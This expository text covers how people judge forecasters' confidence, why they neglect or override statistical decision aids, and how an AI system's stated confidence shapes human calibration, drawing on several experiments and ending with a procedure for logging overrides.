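Some people distrust high confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants who did badly tended to see a highly confident forecaster as more expert, while those who did well tended to favour a moderately confident one, unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. The high scorers presumably recognised that few people can honestly be 95% sure of next year's share prices, but that anyone can be 95% sure of some things.

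Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This could hold even when their average confidence was lower. Varying confidence is a sensible cue up to a point, because forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones give varied probabilities, but random error also makes probabilities vary. The study measured perceived expertise, and assessing actual expertise requires checking advisers' past forecasts against outcomes.

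### Why people discount better advice

The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice because one feels surer of one's own judgment. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked students to play lawyers predicting whether prospective jurors would let terminally ill people end their own lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, and the students saw five facts about each, such as age and religious attendance. Some students could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which they knew had been right for 77% of an earlier group.

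In the first experiment, students looked at the equation for only 30% to 43% of the jurors, depending on whether they had received feedback on their answers during practice. In the final test, students with access to the equation got 65% of their answers right, compared with about 61% for students without it and 74% for the equation alone.

Afterwards, students considered the cases where they had gone against the equation. They were told that either they or the equation must have been right in each one. Students who had received feedback thought they had been right in 49% of these cases, and students who had received none thought they had been right in 61%. Both groups had actually been right in about a quarter of them.

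Students with a lower opinion of statistics also consulted the equation less, so overconfidence wasn't the only reason students neglected it. But the third experiment is good evidence that overconfidence was one cause. Sieck and Arkes gave some students enhanced feedback on their calibration, after simpler feedback had failed in the first two experiments. These students became less overconfident, relied more on the equation and made more accurate predictions.

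Knowing more about a subject can make people less likely to use a helpful decision aid. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment in which people picked baseball's most valuable player for each of 19 years, with the help of a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less and did worse, but were more confident. Similarly, when experienced emergency doctors could choose whether to use an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease, they used it for only 2.8% of patients.

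### How overrides put noise back

Organisations often let staff override an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm's sales forecasts are unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, so its mean squared error is 100. A manager looks at the same data and changes one forecast in five by 15 units, up if the product feels promising and down if it doesn't. If her feelings are unrelated to the algorithm's errors, the forecasts she changes have a mean squared error of 100 + 15² = 325. This raises the mean squared error across all the forecasts to 145.

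If someone at a firm raises an algorithm's sales forecasts as often as she lowers them, her changes add noise but no bias. The firm had avoided that noise by using the algorithm. She may never notice that she is adding it, because if the algorithm's errors follow a bell curve, about 23% of her changes will bring the forecast closer to actual sales, which gives her plenty of successes to remember.

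An override is justified when she has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a customer tells her he has cancelled an order for 30 units, and the algorithm's data don't include the cancellation. Leaving the forecast alone would give a mean squared error of 100 + 30² = 1,000. Subtracting 30 from the forecast brings the error back to 100.

If she has heard only a rumour of the cancellation, with a 50% chance of being true, she should subtract 15, which gives a mean squared error of 325. Subtracting the full 30 would give 550, the same as ignoring the rumour. In general, adjusting the algorithm's forecast reduces the mean squared error only if actual sales in such cases differ from that forecast, on average, by more than half the adjustment and in the same direction.

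She also has to check that the information is new to the algorithm. If the algorithm already uses the order book, subtracting the cancelled order would count it twice. If the same kind of information keeps arriving, it is better to add it to the algorithm, or to make a standard adjustment every time, than to rely on her noticing it.

A manager may also sense something real that she can't put into words, so requiring a written reason for every override could prevent some good ones. The results of her past overrides are a fairer test of her judgment.

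### Who benefits from machine advice

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied how people's calibration affects what they gain from an algorithm. They asked 732 people to judge whether the subjects of 160 photographs were over 21, and randomly gave some participants an AI system's probability for half the photographs. The system was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants knew that it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

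Advice from the AI system raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less accurate people gained more because they had more room to improve. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was better by one standard deviation gained an extra 1.4 points. Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI system was right, and underconfident people did worse mainly on those where it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if overconfident people ignored good advice and underconfident people accepted bad advice. Of the people who received AI advice, 68% would have done better by always following it.

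Caplin and colleagues calculate that access to the AI system reduced the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. They randomised access but not calibration, so for the 61% figure they had to assume that people who learned to be calibrated would gain as much as those who already were.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports a more direct test comparing people who had received help calibrating their self-confidence with people who hadn't. When those who had received help disagreed with an AI system, they more often followed whichever side was more confident. Only the group that received help gave final answers that were more accurate than the system's. But that group was already 78% accurate before seeing the advice, compared with 75% for the system, so better use of advice explains only part of its advantage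 over the system.

Professionals may show the same pattern. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more. But the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.24) when calibration was measured by expected calibration error, so the evidence for professionals is tentative.

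### How a machine's confidence spreads

People who work with an algorithm may also adopt its level of confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to guess whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone. The system was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help.

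While participants worked with the system, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the system's 80%. After they went back to working alone, it was still closer than at the start, although their accuracy hadn't changed. Most were already overconfident but less confident than the system, so this shift made their calibration worse. Confidence shifted less among participants who learned after each question whether they were right, and by the final stage it was no longer significantly closer to the system's than at the start.

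Every participant in the experiment worked with the system, so practice alone might have changed their confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above 80% became less confident, which a general boost to confidence wouldn't explain. But people with unusually high or low averages often move towards the middle when researchers measure them again.

If people adopt a machine's confidence, comparing their confidence with the machine's becomes less useful for deciding whom to believe. In one version of the experiment, the more confident side's answer automatically became the joint decision. A participant with 82% confidence would overrule a system with 80% confidence, even if participants that confident were right only 64% of the time. In this version, worse-calibrated participants had less accurate joint decisions.

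### The November 2026 experiment with cell images

A machine could also improve people's calibration if its confidence is low enough, as *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports. In its experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images, seeing the correct answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new images without answers or predictions, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

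All three groups of 100 saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the developers had trained it on human probability judgments. For the second group, the researchers made these probabilities more extreme to match the model's accuracy, so more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only yes-or-no answers.

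The table shows participants' calibration error, the component of the Brier score described earlier, before they saw the model's predictions and in the final test:

| Form of prediction | Before | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged |
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged |

All three groups also classified about 3 or 4 percentage points more cells correctly than before, with no clear difference between them. The first group's advantage was therefore in how confident its members were. At the start, nearly half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, although participants classified only about 70% of cells correctly. In the final test, the share of these extreme answers fell below 40% in the group that had seen cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two.

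The first group's calibration error and discrimination at the start imply a Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Its results in the final test imply a score of about 0.22, with roughly two-thirds of the gain coming from better calibration.

A likely explanation is that participants copied the model's general level of certainty, as Li and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A well-calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain about most cells, so a novice who is right 70% of the time sees few examples of doubt. The cautious probabilities happened to suit the novices' ability better, but experts might learn from them to be less certain than they should be.

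Participants always judged a cell before seeing the prediction, never revised their answers, and took the final test without the model, so the experiment doesn't show that cautious probabilities lead to better decisions when people can use the model. A doctor using the model needs to know how likely its prediction is to be right. Suppose it gives an 80% probability of a blast for cells that are blasts 97% of the time, and she should order an urgent test only when the probability is above 90%. The cautious figure would lead her to delay a test she should order.

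The paper also cites earlier research in which making an AI system's advice more extreme improved people's decisions, because they trusted the advice more. The paper recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and labelling any version altered for teaching.

### A procedure for using an algorithm's forecast

Someone who regularly decides with the help of an algorithm can guard against both trusting it too much and overriding it too often:

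1. **Set the rule.** Before seeing any forecast, work out the decision threshold and how much weight to give one's own forecast. Setting them later makes it easy to choose whatever supports the preferred action.
2. **Record one's own forecast.** Write down a probability and the main reasons for it before looking at the algorithm's. This keeps the two forecasts independent and leaves a record to check.
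3. **Look at the algorithm's probability and its record together.** Recalibrate the probability if the record calls for it.
4. **Apply the rule.** Override the result only because of information that the algorithm probably lacks, and note what that information is.
5. **Log every override.** Record the algorithm's forecast, the final decision and the outcome, including the overrides that went badly.

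Making one's own forecast takes time, but Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often learn as much from the process as from the final number, and miss this if a machine does it for them. People may become attached to a forecast once they have written it down, as the professional economists did, but deciding in advance how much weight to give it limits the damage.

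A manager can use the log to check whether her overrides are worth making. Suppose she has overridden 40 yes-or-no forecasts, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and she was right 14 times. The algorithm would have been right the other 26 times, so she should override it much less often. If she were as likely as the algorithm to be right in these cases, she would be right 14 or fewer times only about 4% of the time. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, she should compare the total loss from her decisions with the loss from following the algorithm.

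When the manager overrides a recommendation to launch a product, the log can't show how the product would have sold. If the stakes are low, she can toss a coin to decide whether each override takes effect, then compare the results of the overrides that did with those that didn't.
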